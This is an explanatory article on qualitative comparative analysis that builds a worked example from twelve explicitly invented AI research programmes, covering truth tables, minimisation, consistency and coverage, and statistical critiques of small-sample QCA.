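# Qualitative comparative analysis for small sets of research programmes

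## How the method works, shown on twelve invented programmes

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a social science method for finding which combinations of features go together with a result across a set of cases, such as countries, hospitals, aid projects or research programmes. A researcher records which features each case has and whether the result occurred, groups the cases by their combinations of features, and uses simple logic to reduce the list to a few statements of the form "wherever A and B occur together, the result occurs too". QCA suits questions with few cases and many possible causes, and it can handle cases that reach the same result through different combinations of features.

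AI developers adopt some methods from AI alignment, the research field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, but not others. Anyone studying why would have perhaps a dozen research programmes to compare, each different from the others in several ways. Whether QCA works with so few depends on its mechanics, which are simple enough to work through on paper.

### From interaction effects to Boolean algebra

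The American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced QCA in *The Comparative Method* (1987). In his *Introduction to the 2014 Edition*, Ragin (2014) traced the method to his frustration with the statistics he had learned as a student. He admired Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), which compares a handful of countries and links their different political outcomes to different combinations of earlier conditions. Moore's argument did not fit the usual statistical approach, in which each independent variable has a separate effect.

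Ragin and Daniel Chirot then studied the Romanian peasant revolt of 1907. The combination of peasant traditionalism and the arrival of market forces in farming best explained where the revolt was most intense. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, and Ragin spent years trying to make models with such effects reliable, especially when the effects combined three or more factors. He gave up because terms for high-order interactions overlap so heavily with the factors they contain that researchers can often choose which effect to report. He went back to books he had read as an adolescent on set theory, switching circuits and Boolean algebra (the algebra of true and false).

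QCA's main tool is the truth table, which engineers were already using. Claude Shannon pioneered the use of truth tables for electrical circuits at MIT, though according to *The truth table*, a chapter in an online manual of QCA, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had proposed something very similar for social research in 1937. Ragin added a view of causation in which an outcome usually comes from several conditions acting together, different combinations may lead to the same outcome, and a condition that helps in one setting may do nothing, or do harm, in another.

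The 1987 version handles only yes-or-no features. Each feature defines a crisp set, to which a case either belongs (1) or does not (0). Ragin later extended the method to fuzzy sets, in which a case can belong to a degree, say 0.7. The rules for turning evidence about a case into a membership score are called calibration, and the thresholds a researcher chooses can change the result. The example below uses crisp sets and assumes the cases have already been scored.

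### Necessary, sufficient, and neither

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs when the condition is present. Air is necessary for a house fire but not sufficient, because most houses contain air without being on fire.

A short circuit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fire. Many fires start without one, and many short circuits trip a fuse and do no damage. Yet an investigator who blames a particular fire on a short circuit may well be right. If there was dry timber beside the wiring and the fuse was missing, the three together were enough to start the fire, and the timber and missing fuse would not have started it without the short circuit. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called a factor like the short circuit an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a combination that is itself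 *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. *Pathways to Change* (Befani, 2016), a guide to QCA for evaluators of development aid, applies the idea to aid projects. A project can be indispensable to success in one context and make no difference in another, and an evaluator who looks only for factors that matter everywhere will miss it.

QCA treats these as relations between sets. A combination is sufficient if the cases that have it form a subset of the cases with the outcome, and necessary if the cases with the outcome form a subset of the cases that have it. Subset claims are asymmetric, unlike correlations. Ragin's example is the claim that developed countries are democratic. Poor democracies don't contradict this claim, however many there are, but they would weaken a correlation between development and democracy, because a correlation coefficient depends both on the outcome being present with the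 condition and on its being absent without it.

In QCA, a combination is called "sufficient" when all, or nearly all, recorded cases with that combination also have the outcome. The table alone doesn't show that the combination *produced* the outcome. That claim also needs support from knowledge of the cases.

### The twelve programmes

The programmes in this example are imaginary. None of them stands for a real organisation, agenda or method, and the pattern among them is no evidence about AI alignment. Each has, or lacks, four conditions:

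- **L**: the team works inside a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models.
- **M**: a public metric, such as a benchmark score that anyone can check, tracks the programme's progress.
- **C**: the method is cheap to run once the AI system is in use.
- **D**: somebody outside the developer, such as a regulator or a large customer, demands the method.

The outcome, U, is that an AI developer adopted the method.

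| Case | L | M | C | D | Adopted (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

It is worth taking the conditions one at a time before combining them.

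| Condition | Programmes that have it | Successes among these | Share of all six successes that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 6 | 4 | 4/6 |
| M | 6 | 4 | 4/6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5/6 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3/6 |

No single condition is necessary for success, because none has the 6/6 in the last column that a necessary condition would have. Cases 4 and 5 succeeded without a team inside a developer, cases 2 and 6 without a metric, case 4 with an expensive method, and cases 1, 2 and 6 without outside demand. The absence of a condition is not necessary either, since each of the four conditions was present in at least three of the successes. No single condition is sufficient, because the number in the third column is always lower than the number in the second.

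Cheapness comes closest on both counts. Five of the six cheap methods were adopted, compared with one of the six expensive ones. The exceptions are case 10, which was cheap but not adopted, and case 4, which was expensive but adopted. A researcher looking for the most important factor would probably stop at cheapness, while QCA starts from such exceptions and looks for what else differed.

### The truth table

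The next step is to build a truth table, which has one row for each possible combination of conditions. Four yes-or-no conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rows, and *k* conditions give 2 to the power *k*. Each case goes in the row it matches.

| L M C D | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 0 | 2, 6 | success |
| 1 1 1 0 | 1 | success |
| 1 1 1 1 | 3 | success |
| 0 1 1 1 | 5 | success |
| 0 1 0 1 | 4 | success |
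| 1 1 0 0 | 12 | failure |
| 1 0 0 0 | 7 | failure |
| 0 1 0 0 | 9 | failure |
| 0 0 1 0 | 10 | failure |
| 0 0 0 1 | 11 | failure |
| 0 0 0 0 | 8 | failure |
| 0 0 1 1 | none | unknown |
| 0 1 1 0 | none | unknown |
| 1 0 0 1 | none | unknown |
| 1 0 1 1 | none | unknown |
| 1 1 0 1 | none | unknown |

The twelve programmes fill eleven rows, because cases 2 and 6 are identical on all four conditions. Each of the other ten rows is based on a single programme. Five rows are empty. The standard term in the literature for an empty row is "logical remainder", though "unobserved combination" is plainer.

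Five empty rows out of sixteen is a good result. A standard teaching dataset on the survival of European democracies between the two world wars has eighteen countries and five conditions, and the countries fill only nine of the thirty-two rows. *The Logical Minimization*, a chapter on QCA software for the programming language R, points out that adding cases does not solve the problem if they all cluster in the same few rows. It cites an analysis of a British cohort study with some 17,000 people that still left much of the truth table empty. With twelve programmes, a fifth condition would guarantee at least twenty empty rows.

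No row in the invented table contains both successes and failures. A row that did would be called contradictory. Dropping condition D, outside demand, would create one by putting cases 4 and 9 in the same row. Both work outside the frontier developers on an expensive method with a public metric, but one succeeded and the other failed. Ragin treats a contradiction as a sign that the researcher has probably left out a condition that matters and should return to the cases to find it. In this example, restoring D separates the two cases.

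The same thing happens in the interwar data. With four conditions, two rows contain both survivors and failures. Adding government stability as a fifth condition separates them completely, but each added condition doubles the number of rows.

### Shortening the table

In QCA notation, an asterisk means "and", a plus sign means "or", and a tilde means "not". So `L*C*~D` describes a programme that is inside a developer, has a cheap method, and has no outside demand. The plus sign does not mean addition, so a programme that satisfies both sides of an "or" is no more adopted than one that satisfies only one side.

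Written out in full, the five successful rows make an unwieldy formula:

`L*~M*C*~D + L*M*C*~D + L*M*C*D + ~L*M*C*D + ~L*M*~C*D`

A single rule shortens the successful rows. If two of them differ in exactly one condition, that condition made no difference between them, so they merge into one shorter combination without it. This is the logic of a controlled experiment, which varies one factor and keeps everything else fixed. The philosopher W. V. Quine worked out the procedure in the 1950s, and Edward McCluskey extended it in 1956 to design cheaper switching circuits.

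In the invented table the successful rows happen to form a chain, each differing from the next in one condition:

1010 — 1110 — 1111 — 0111 — 0101

Each link in the chain gives one merger.

- 1010 and 1110 differ only in M, which leaves `L*C*~D`.
- 1110 and 1111 differ only in D, which leaves `L*M*C`.
- 1111 and 0111 differ only in L, which leaves `M*C*D`.
- 0111 and 0101 differ only in C, which leaves `~L*M*D`.

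The rule then applies again to the shortened combinations, but two of these can merge only if they involve the same conditions and differ on just one. No two of the four meet this requirement, so the shortening stops. The remaining combinations are called prime implicants.

What remains is to choose as few of them as possible while still accounting for every successful row.

| Shortened combination | 1010 | 1110 | 1111 | 0111 | 0101 |
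|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `L*C*~D` | x | x | | | |
| `L*M*C` | | x | x | | |
| `M*C*D` | | | x | x | |
| `~L*M*D` | | | | x | x |

Only `L*C*~D` accounts for the row at the left end of the chain, and only `~L*M*D` for the row at the right end, so both must stay. Together they take care of four rows. The middle row, 1111, needs one more combination, and either of its neighbours will do. There are two answers, equally short and equally faithful to the table:

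`L*C*~D + ~L*M*D + L*M*C`

`L*C*~D + ~L*M*D + M*C*D`

This is model ambiguity, where two or more solutions fit the same table equally well. Here the ambiguity is in how to explain the success of case 3, the one programme with everything in its favour. In the top formula, the explanation is an inside team, a metric and a cheap method. The bottom formula replaces the inside team with outside demand. The twelve cases can't show which formula is right, so a researcher who printed only one would be presenting an arbitrary choice as a finding. Ties can involve many more solutions. *The Logical Minimization* prints one analysis of the interwar data, with a deliberately low bar for success, in which five solutions fit equally well.

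Both formulas are versions of the *conservative* solution, so called because it makes no assumptions about the unobserved combinations. (Older texts call it the complex solution.) The pairing used only the five successful rows, so removing the failures (cases 7 to 12) from the table would not change the result.

### Using the rows that no case fills

The conservative formulas include the term `L*C*~D`, which covers programmes inside a developer with a cheap method and *no* outside demand. The lack of demand probably didn't contribute to their success, but we can't tell from the table because no programme in it has L, C and D without M (row 1011). If one existed and had succeeded, every row with both L and C would be a success, and we could drop `~D`.

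The *parsimonious* solution counts any unobserved combination as a success wherever that shortens the result. The result can then be shortened as long as it doesn't include a combination that failed, and this can again be done by hand.

Start with single conditions. L alone will not do, because case 7 has L and failed. Case 9 rules out M, case 10 rules out C, and case 11 rules out D. Case 8, which has none of the four conditions, rules out every explanation by a single absence. Turning to pairs, case 12 rules out `L*M`, and cases 7 to 11 rule out every pair that includes an absence. Five pairs survive, in the sense that no failed programme has them: `L*C`, `L*D`, `M*C`, `M*D` and `C*D`. Only `L*C` accounts for cases 2 and 6, and only `M*D` accounts for case 4. Between them these two pairs account for all six successes, so the other three are superfluous. The parsimonious solution is

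`L*C + M*D`

A method was adopted if it came from inside a developer and was cheap to run, or if it had a public metric and outsiders demanded it. This solution no longer has the tie or the awkward absences.

The formula relies on two guesses about empty rows of the truth table. `L*C` covers four rows, including the empty row 1011, and `M*D` covers four, including the empty row 1101. The formula therefore predicts that an expensive method from inside a developer, with a metric and outside demand, would succeed, though nobody has seen such a programme. An engineer can safely take this shortcut because it doesn't matter what a circuit does with inputs it never receives, but a researcher who takes it is making a claim about the world. The other three empty rows, 0011, 0110 and 1001, lie on neither path, so the solution doesn't predict success for them.

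Some guesses about unobserved combinations are much worse than others. *The Logical Minimization* illustrates this with a study of city fires. Air is present at every fire, so all the combinations without air are unobserved. An unrestricted algorithm may count some of them as fires to shorten the result, and the solution would then assume that fires can burn without air. To prevent this, Ragin and Sonnett proposed in 2005 to sort unobserved combinations into "easy" and "difficult" ones. The researcher states in advance how each condition should contribute to the outcome, and the analysis may use only the unobserved combinations that agree with those expectations. The result is called the *intermediate* solution.

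Suppose the researcher expects each of the four conditions to help when present. Row 1011 is then an easy case, because it is the successful row 1010 with demand added, and added demand should not hurt. Row 1101 is also easy, because it is the successful row 0101 with an inside team added. The intermediate solution is `L*C + M*D`, the same as the parsimonious one.

Now suppose the researcher is unsure about demand, perhaps because a company might resist a method that outsiders press on it. Row 1011 is no longer easy, so `~D` stays and the result is `L*C*~D + M*D`. Changing one opinion about one condition has changed the result for the same twelve programmes.

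| Solution | Unobserved rows counted as successes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | none | `L*C*~D + ~L*M*D` plus either `L*M*C` or `M*C*D` |
| Intermediate, expecting every condition to help | 1011, 1101 | `L*C + M*D` |
| Intermediate, with no expectation about D | 1101 | `L*C*~D + M*D` |
| Parsimonious | any that shorten the result (here 1011, 1101) | `L*C + M*D` |

Adding unobserved rows can only shorten a solution or leave its length unchanged, so solutions range from the conservative, which is the longest, to the parsimonious, which is the shortest. Specialists disagree about which solution in this range to report as the finding.

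### Consistency and coverage

Each combination in a solution is a path to the outcome, and two numbers describe how well a path fits the cases.

*Consistency* is the share of cases on the path that show the outcome:

consistency = successes on the path ÷ all cases on the path

Ragin (2024), in *QCA Research Notes*, describes consistency as a measure of how closely a combination of conditions comes to being a subset of the outcome. A score of 1 means the combination is a perfect subset, so no programme with that combination failed.

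*Coverage* is the share of cases with the outcome that lie on the path:

coverage = successes on the path ÷ all successes

| Path | Cases on it | Consistency | Coverage | Successes on this path only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `L*C` | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4/4 = 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1, 2, 6 |
| `M*D` | 3, 4, 5 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4, 5 |
| Either path | 1 to 6 | 6/6 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 | |

The two coverage figures add up to 7/6 because case 3 is on both paths. Software therefore usually also reports unique coverage, the share of successes that no other path covers, which is 3/6 for `L*C` and 2/6 for `M*D`. Paths overlap in real data too. In the conservative solution for the interwar democracies, one path covers four of the eight survivors and the other covers six, because France and Sweden are on both.

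The consistency is perfect because the programmes are invented. If a thirteenth programme had the same profile as cases 2 and 6 (inside a developer, with a cheap method, and neither of the other two conditions) but failed, row 1010 would become contradictory, with two successes out of three, and the consistency of `L*C` would fall to 4/5. The researcher would then need a threshold to decide whether 2/3 is high enough for the row to count as a success.

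The two formulas share a numerator, so their denominators are easy to mix up. The worked example in *Using qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in systematic reviews of complex interventions* (Thomas, O'Mara-Eves and Brunton, 2014) defines consistency by dividing by all cases with the outcome. That is the right calculation for testing whether a combination is *necessary*. For sufficiency it gives the coverage, so a reader who followed it would give `L*C` a consistency of 4/6 instead of 1.

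The solution also illustrates INUS conditions. A team inside a developer is not enough alone (case 7 failed), and neither is a cheap method (case 10 failed), but all four programmes with both succeeded. The pair is not necessary, since cases 4 and 5 succeeded by the other path. If the formula describes causes, L is therefore an insufficient but needed part of an unnecessary but sufficient combination, and so are C, M and D. No single condition is necessary, but the whole formula is, because every success lies on one path or the other.

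### A published analysis of twelve cases

The worked example by Thomas and colleagues also has twelve cases, which are real studies of community projects to promote breastfeeding. The outcome is that a project was highly effective, scored at four levels from 0 to 1, which makes it a fuzzy set. The researchers began with three conditions drawn from their theory of community engagement: whether community members had defined the health need, whether they had helped to design the project, and whether lay people had led it.

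Three conditions give a truth table with eight rows, and the studies filled six of them. Thomas and colleagues reported that only one row, containing a single study, reached their consistency threshold of 0.75, and they concluded that the three conditions explained little. That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the truth table lists 0.666 for both of the two fullest rows, while the effectiveness scores in their data table average 0.80 and 0.78. With the higher figures, both rows would have reached the threshold.

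Having set the original conditions aside, the team went back to the twelve studies and built two new ones: how intensive the support was around the time of birth, and how good it was. The new truth table had four rows, all of them filled. Three passed the threshold, and the pairing rule reduced them to `intensity + quality`, meaning that either one was enough. (The article prints an asterisk in the final formula, with a note that it stands for "or" there, contrary to the usual notation.)

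Ragin recommends returning to the cases to find better conditions, and the finding makes sense as advice to people who run such projects. But the researchers chose intensity and quality after reading the twelve studies, then used those two conditions to explain the same studies, so the good fit is not an independent test of them.

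## The advocates' view that a dozen cases can be enough

Advocates of QCA think that comparing twelve cases on four explanatory conditions can be worthwhile, even though most statistical methods would need many more cases. In the preface to *The Comparative Method*, Ragin wrote that his technique could serve for a few cases or for hundreds. The political scientists Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann, who wrote a textbook on the method, and evaluators such as Befani have since developed the argument for small studies. They argue that a small comparison answers a different question from a statistical one, and that knowing the cases well partly makes up for having so few.

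### What an average hides

Ragin complains in that preface that statistical techniques change the question a researcher set out to answer. A researcher who wants to know in which settings a cause has an effect ends up estimating its average influence across a sample, because that is what the technique produces. Mahoney and Goertz, in *A Tale of Two Cultures* (2006), describe the same split between two research traditions. Quantitative researchers estimate the average effect of a variable, while qualitative researchers try to explain individual cases and expect to find a few distinct paths to the same outcome.

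Averages can hide exceptions, as the invented programmes show. Developers adopted cheap methods at a rate 67 percentage points higher than expensive ones. The corresponding gap is 33 points for an inside team, 33 for a public metric and about 38 for outside demand. A ranking of single factors therefore puts cheapness first by a wide margin, even though cases 4 and 10 are exceptions.

Splitting the programmes by location explains the exceptions. Inside a developer, all four cheap methods succeeded and both expensive ones failed, a gap of 100 percentage points. Outside, one of the two cheap methods and one of the four expensive ones succeeded, a gap of 25 points. That smaller gap disappears when each cheap method is compared with an expensive one that matches it on the other three conditions.

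| Shared conditions | Expensive method | Cheap method | Did cheapness change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, no metric, no demand | case 7 failed | cases 2 and 6 succeeded | yes |
| Inside, metric, no demand | case 12 failed | case 1 succeeded | yes |
| Outside, no metric, no demand | case 8 failed | case 10 failed | no |
| Outside, metric, demand | case 4 succeeded | case 5 succeeded | no |

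Low running costs determined the outcome for programmes inside developers but made no difference for programmes outside them. If the manager of an outside programme read the ranking and spent a year cutting running costs, she would be acting on an average that doesn't describe any outside programme.

Statisticians can use interaction terms for this purpose. Ragin, who describes himself as an avid user of statistics, concedes this but argues that statistical methods discourage people from noticing such problems. With twelve cases, the difficulty is more practical. A model with every possible interaction among four yes-or-no factors has sixteen coefficients, more than there are programmes. QCA avoids this difficulty by recording which combinations went with which results instead of estimating coefficients. The drawback is that most of the comparisons in the table above involve one programme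 on each side, so a single wrong score could reverse any of them.

### Why failure gets its own analysis

QCA's advocates hold that the conditions that explain why an outcome occurs can differ from those that explain why it doesn't, as Thomann and Maggetti write in *Designing Research With Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)* (2020). A correlation, by contrast, puts success and failure at two ends of one scale, so whatever explains one explains the other in reverse. Befani strongly recommends that evaluators analyse both success and failure. In *Analytic Induction for Social Research* (2023), Ragin goes further for a related method, analytic induction, which looks for conditions shared by the cases that have an outcome. He treats the negative cases as instances of some other outcome, to be studied separately. In QCA, the negative cases stay in the table because they help to decide which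 rows count as successes.

To explain failure in the invented table, the researcher shortens the six failed rows instead of the five successful ones. No single absence is enough, since some programme succeeded without each of the four conditions. Among pairs, no success combines an expensive method with a lack of outside demand, and that pair accounts for cases 7, 8, 9 and 12. Cases 10 and 11 remain. What they share is that both lack an inside team and a metric, and no success lacks both of those either. The shortest solution for failure is therefore

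`~L*~M + ~C*~D`

A programme failed if it had neither an inside team nor a public metric, or if its method was expensive and nobody outside demanded it. Both paths have perfect consistency. The first path covers three of the six failures and the second covers four, because case 8 is on both.

Suppose the manager of case 9 wants to know what to change. Her programme is outside a developer, has a metric, and offers an expensive method that nobody demands. The success solution, `L*C + M*D`, shows that finding outside demand would put her on a path that worked for case 4. She is also considering moving her team into a developer, which would give her the combination 1100. That combination is on neither path to success, either because it failed or because nobody has tried it. The failure solution shows that it was tried and failed in case 12, and that every other programme with an expensive method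 and no demand failed too.

Negating the failure solution gives a checklist. To avoid both paths to failure, a programme needs an inside team or a metric, and it also needs a cheap method or outside demand. All six successes meet this test, and so would four of the five combinations that no programme has tried. Two of those four lie on a path to success. The other two are a cheap outside method with a metric but no demand, and an expensive inside method with demand but no metric. They lie on no path in either formula, so neither formula predicts how they would turn out.

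In a yes-or-no table, though, the argument from asymmetry is weaker than it sounds. If programmes had filled all sixteen rows without contradictions, the failure solution would be the exact logical opposite of the success solution, and anyone could derive it without looking at the failures again. The opposite of `L*C + M*D` is

`~L*~M + ~L*~D + ~M*~C + ~C*~D`

and the failure solution has only two of these four pairs. The entire difference comes from the two untried combinations just described. What the manager gains from the separate analysis is a clear view of where the evidence stops.

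The shorter formula also relies on a guess. It assumes failure for row 0011, a cheap method from outside with demand but no metric. Case 10 was cheap but lacked demand, case 11 had demand but was not cheap, and both failed, but no programme had the two together. Someone who expects both conditions to help has no reason to assume that a programme with both would fail. Without that guess, `~L*~M` becomes two longer paths, `~L*~M*~C` and `~L*~M*~D`, so a manager with a cheap method and eager customers should not conclude from the shorter formula that her programme will fail.

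### Describing everything there is

Statisticians worry about small samples chiefly because they may misrepresent the population. That worry doesn't apply if the twelve programmes are the whole population. Befani argues that when a dataset covers every case, the relations in it hold for every case and differ little from descriptive statistics. Thomann and Maggetti add that a significance test on a full population yields "nonsensical inference to a nonexistent population". On this view, the statement that developers adopted all four cheap methods from inside teams needs no margin of error, just as a census needs none.

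The argument is sound for past cases. But someone deciding whether to fund a thirteenth programme needs a prediction, and evaluators rarely stop at description. Befani's guide includes a fictitious example, modelled on a real evaluation, in which eight countries try to base health policy on evidence. It ends with advice, including a table that forecasts the chances of success for different mixes of interventions, from "low" to "very high". One of the lessons she draws is that countries can't use an unfavourable political context as an excuse, because three succeeded without political support. That lesson is fair, but the eight countries fill only three of the eight possible truth-table rows, and none had political support while lacking a workable solution, so we don't know whether political support could have helped such a country succeed.

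Befani offers a rough test for generalising beyond the cases studied. She calculates how often all the cases would agree if each result were a coin toss, counting agreement in either direction. The probability is about 3 per cent with six cases, which is under the usual 5 per cent limit, but 12.5 per cent with four and 25 per cent with three. In the invented table, `L*C` rests on four programmes and `M*D` on three, so neither passes. The test also favours them, because it assumes that the researcher chose the path before seeing the results. It assumes independent cases as well, and Befani knows of no QCA study that drew its cases at random.

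Counting every programme eliminates sampling error, but it doesn't remove luck in the events themselves. If a developer adopted a method because one executive happened to hear a talk, the table still records a success for that programme's combination of conditions.

The advocates' better answer is to limit the claim. Thomann and Maggetti recommend that researchers define scope conditions, the specific circumstances in which they think a finding holds. A researcher might say that cheap methods from inside teams get adopted at companies like these, in a market like this one. That gives the funder of a similar programme some reason for optimism and a claim she can check. Read strictly, the claim would be refuted the first time a developer turned down such a method. Until then, how much weight it deserves depends on whether anyone can explain *why* the combination worked, and the researcher has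 to look beyond the truth table for that explanation.

### Going back to the cases

Schneider and Wagemann argue that QCA is a research approach as well as a technique for analysing data. The technique consists of building the truth table and shortening it. The approach also includes the work before and after, such as collecting more data, reconsidering which cases belong in the study and redefining concepts. BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative comparative analysis* notes that scoring the cases is useful even before any calculation, because evaluators and the people affected have to discuss and define success openly. INTRAC's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)* (2017), a guide from a British organisation that trains development charities, tells the analyst to return to the individual cases after running the software, to check whether the findings make sense and whether the scores, the conditions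 or the theory need revision.

Befani illustrates this with six projects in Africa and India that used information technology to report broken water points. The outcome was whether anyone repaired them. She scored each project on three conditions: sufficient funds, clear responsibilities and available spare parts. Three projects met all three conditions, and repairs followed. Human Sensor Web, in Zanzibar, had clear responsibilities and spare parts but not enough money, and repairs did not follow. Befani infers that money makes the difference when the other two conditions are in place.

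Maji Matone in Tanzania had spare parts but neither sufficient funds nor clear responsibilities, and it succeeded. Human Sensor Web differed only in having clear responsibilities, and it failed. By the logic that singled out money, unclear responsibilities explain Maji Matone's success. Befani does not draw this conclusion. She says that Maji Matone is clearly different from the other successes and needs its own explanation. That is sensible, but the explanation cannot be found in the table, though someone who knew what happened in Tanzania might find it. The example supports the advocates, because it shows that a few cases are worth more when researchers understand them well than when they have only the table entries. It also shows how much discretion the advocates are asking for, since Befani accepted one comparison and set aside another of identical form because only the first made sense.

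Returning to the cases can also simplify a table. Another of Befani's examples concerns a nutrition programme in Bangladesh, with three conditions: whether the mother or the grandmother received the training, which of them controlled the household's food, and whether the programme handed out food supplements. Children's nutrition improved in two of the eight combinations, both of which included supplements. In one, the mother received the training and controlled the food, and in the other, the grandmother did. These combinations differ in two conditions, so the pairing rule can't merge them. A human reader notices that in both, the person trained also controlled the food. Replacing the two conditions with one, "same person", cuts the table from eight rows to four and explains every result.

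Critics see a danger in this freedom. The political scientist Simon Hug argued in 2013 that inductive use of QCA, combined with measurement errors, leads to unsound inferences. As in the breastfeeding study, conditions chosen from the cases get no independent test, and a researcher who keeps revising can make the table agree with almost any theory. In Befani's account of ordinary practice, it is fairly rare for an analysis to confirm the initial hypotheses, and fairly common for analysts to remove conditions or try new models. They stop when they reach a "good solution", one that is easy to interpret, covers most cases and is reliable enough. The consistency score of that solution does not reflect the models they discarded.

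A researcher can easily resolve a contradiction by accident. Without outside demand in the table, cases 4 and 9 contradict each other, and she would look for a feature that separates them. A feature assigned by coin toss would separate them half the time. If she considered five such features, the chance that at least one would work is 31 in 32, or 97 per cent. Adding that feature would give her a table free of contradictions, but with a condition that has no bearing on adoption. Statistical critics have used simulations with random data to raise the same worry about whole tables.

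Thomann and Maggetti reply that Hug holds QCA to the rules of hypothesis testing when much of its use is exploratory. A researcher can legitimately draw a new idea from some cases without claiming that it applies to a wider population. They also argue that close knowledge of the cases reduces scoring errors before the analysis begins. For researchers who do start with a theory, they recommend a procedure from Ragin that compares the theory with the solution piece by piece. Suppose the theory, written down in advance, was that developers adopt cheap methods. Compared with the solution `L*C + M*D`, that theory holds for cases 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. It needs extending to cover case 4, an expensive method that succeeded through a metric and outside demand, and narrowing to exclude case 10, a cheap method that failed. The researcher should then study cases 4 and 10 closely.

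This is a good answer to the charge that exploration is illegitimate, but it means the resulting formula can't be said to have passed a test. The appeal to case knowledge is harder to assess. Interviews with the people who ran cases 4 and 9 would probably rule out a feature assigned by coin toss, but a well-informed researcher can usually think of a reason why a real feature mattered. Readers could judge better if researchers wrote down their theory first and reported every model they tried. Fresh cases would also help, but a study that already includes every programme has none left.

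### How many cases the guides ask for

Published advice on the minimum number of cases varies a good deal, largely because the figures have different bases. Befani gives the lowest figure, saying that QCA needs at least three to five cases to show its potential and that it is difficult to imagine it doing so with three or fewer. This reflects the minimum for any systematic comparison and is not based on a calculation. With five cases, even a three-condition truth table would have at least three empty rows.

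INTRAC gives a range of 10 to 50 cases and reports that ten is "often quoted as a practical minimum", while noting that opinions vary. Sets of this size are too large for purely qualitative comparison and too small for conventional statistics. *Mixed Methods and Cross-Cutting Approaches*, a chapter in a handbook of policy evaluation, states that QCA was originally developed for the same range, although Ragin's preface set no such limits. Researchers also use QCA on more than 50 cases, and Greckhamer, Misangyi and Fiss (2013) wrote guidance for using it on large samples of organisations. As Thomann and Maggetti point out, nobody can know all the cases closely in samples of that size, so the argument that researchers can return to the cases no longer applies in its original form.

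Other writers make the minimum depend on the number of conditions. Befani reproduces a table by Axel Marx and Adrian Duşa (2011), who generated random data and recorded how often it produced at least one contradictory row. If random data nearly always produces a contradiction, a real table without one is less likely to be a fluke. Marx and Duşa suggest a benchmark of 90 per cent, which requires 10 cases for three conditions, 13 for four and 18 for five. With twelve cases, random data produces a contradiction 98 per cent of the time for three conditions but 87 per cent for four, so the invented table, with four conditions, is one programme short. These percentages are calculated, but the 90 per cent benchmark is a choice.

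A researcher with too few cases for the number of conditions can add cases or drop conditions. *Case-to-Condition Ratios in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, an article in the journal *Field Methods*, recommends adding cases. That is sound advice when more cases exist, but a population of twelve programmes has no more to add. Dropping a condition also has a drawback, since leaving out demand puts cases 4 and 9 back in the same row.

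Thomann and Maggetti consider the number of combinations observed more important than the number of cases. By that measure the invented table does well, but thirteen programmes that filled only four rows would do badly, even though they meet the benchmark. *Navigating the Complexities of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, an article for evaluators, warns more generally against mechanically following doubtful "standards of good practice". A researcher planning a study of twelve real programmes would still do well to start with three conditions and add a fourth only if the cases give a strong reason for it.

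## The statistical critics' view that a dozen cases will fit almost any pattern

A truth table built from twelve programmes will nearly always yield a formula, whether it uses three conditions or four. Statistical critics of QCA object that the formula comes with no estimate of how often chance would produce one that fits as well. Consistency and coverage describe how well the formula fits the recorded cases, so both would be just as high if the conditions had nothing to do with adoption and the same pattern of successes had arisen by chance.

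The sociologist Stanley Lieberson raised this objection and proposed a test, which Gibson and Vann later turned into software in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2018). The researcher runs QCA on the real data, then reassigns the values at random among the cases, keeping the totals the same, and runs it again. If the shuffled data also produce a formula, the original formula is weak evidence. *How Inductive Use and Measurement Error Lead to Problematic Inference* (Hug 2013) accepts QCA as a way to test hypotheses that allow no exceptions, provided the measurements contain no errors. Hug thinks political science has few such hypotheses and that error-free measurement is largely an illusion. *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller 2015) adds that QCA was not designed as a statistical technique, so its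 users cannot calculate how likely a pattern was to arise by chance.

### Dealing out the successes

The invented table is small enough to carry out Lieberson's test by counting. The test keeps the four conditions fixed and randomly assigns six "adopted" and six "not adopted" outcomes to the twelve programmes. There are 924 equally likely ways to assign them, and the assignment is unrelated to location, metrics, cost or demand.

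Suppose six success cards and six failure cards are dealt at random to the twelve programmes. Cases 2 and 6 are the only programmes that share a truth table row, so a contradictory row arises only if they get different cards. If they get the same card, QCA finds a solution with a consistency of 1 and a coverage of 1, however the other ten cards fall. Both succeed in 210 of the 924 possible deals and both fail in another 210, so the chance of a perfect solution is 420/924, or about 45 per cent.

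If the researcher had written down `L*C + M*D` before she saw any outcomes, a perfect fit would be striking evidence. The formula divides the twelve programmes six and six, and only one of the 924 ways to assign six successes among them matches that division exactly. If she derived the formula from the outcomes, the same fit is hardly any evidence, even though the formula and the scores are identical.

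An advocate could fairly reply that most of the 420 deals need long formulas, whereas `L*C + M*D` is short. Shortness does matter somewhat, but it can also be assessed by counting.

| What fits the outcomes perfectly | Deals out of 924 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Some formula, of any length | 420 | 45% |
| Some formula with at most two paths and at most two conditions on each | 56 | 6% |
| `L*C + M*D`, fixed beforehand | 1 | 0.1% |

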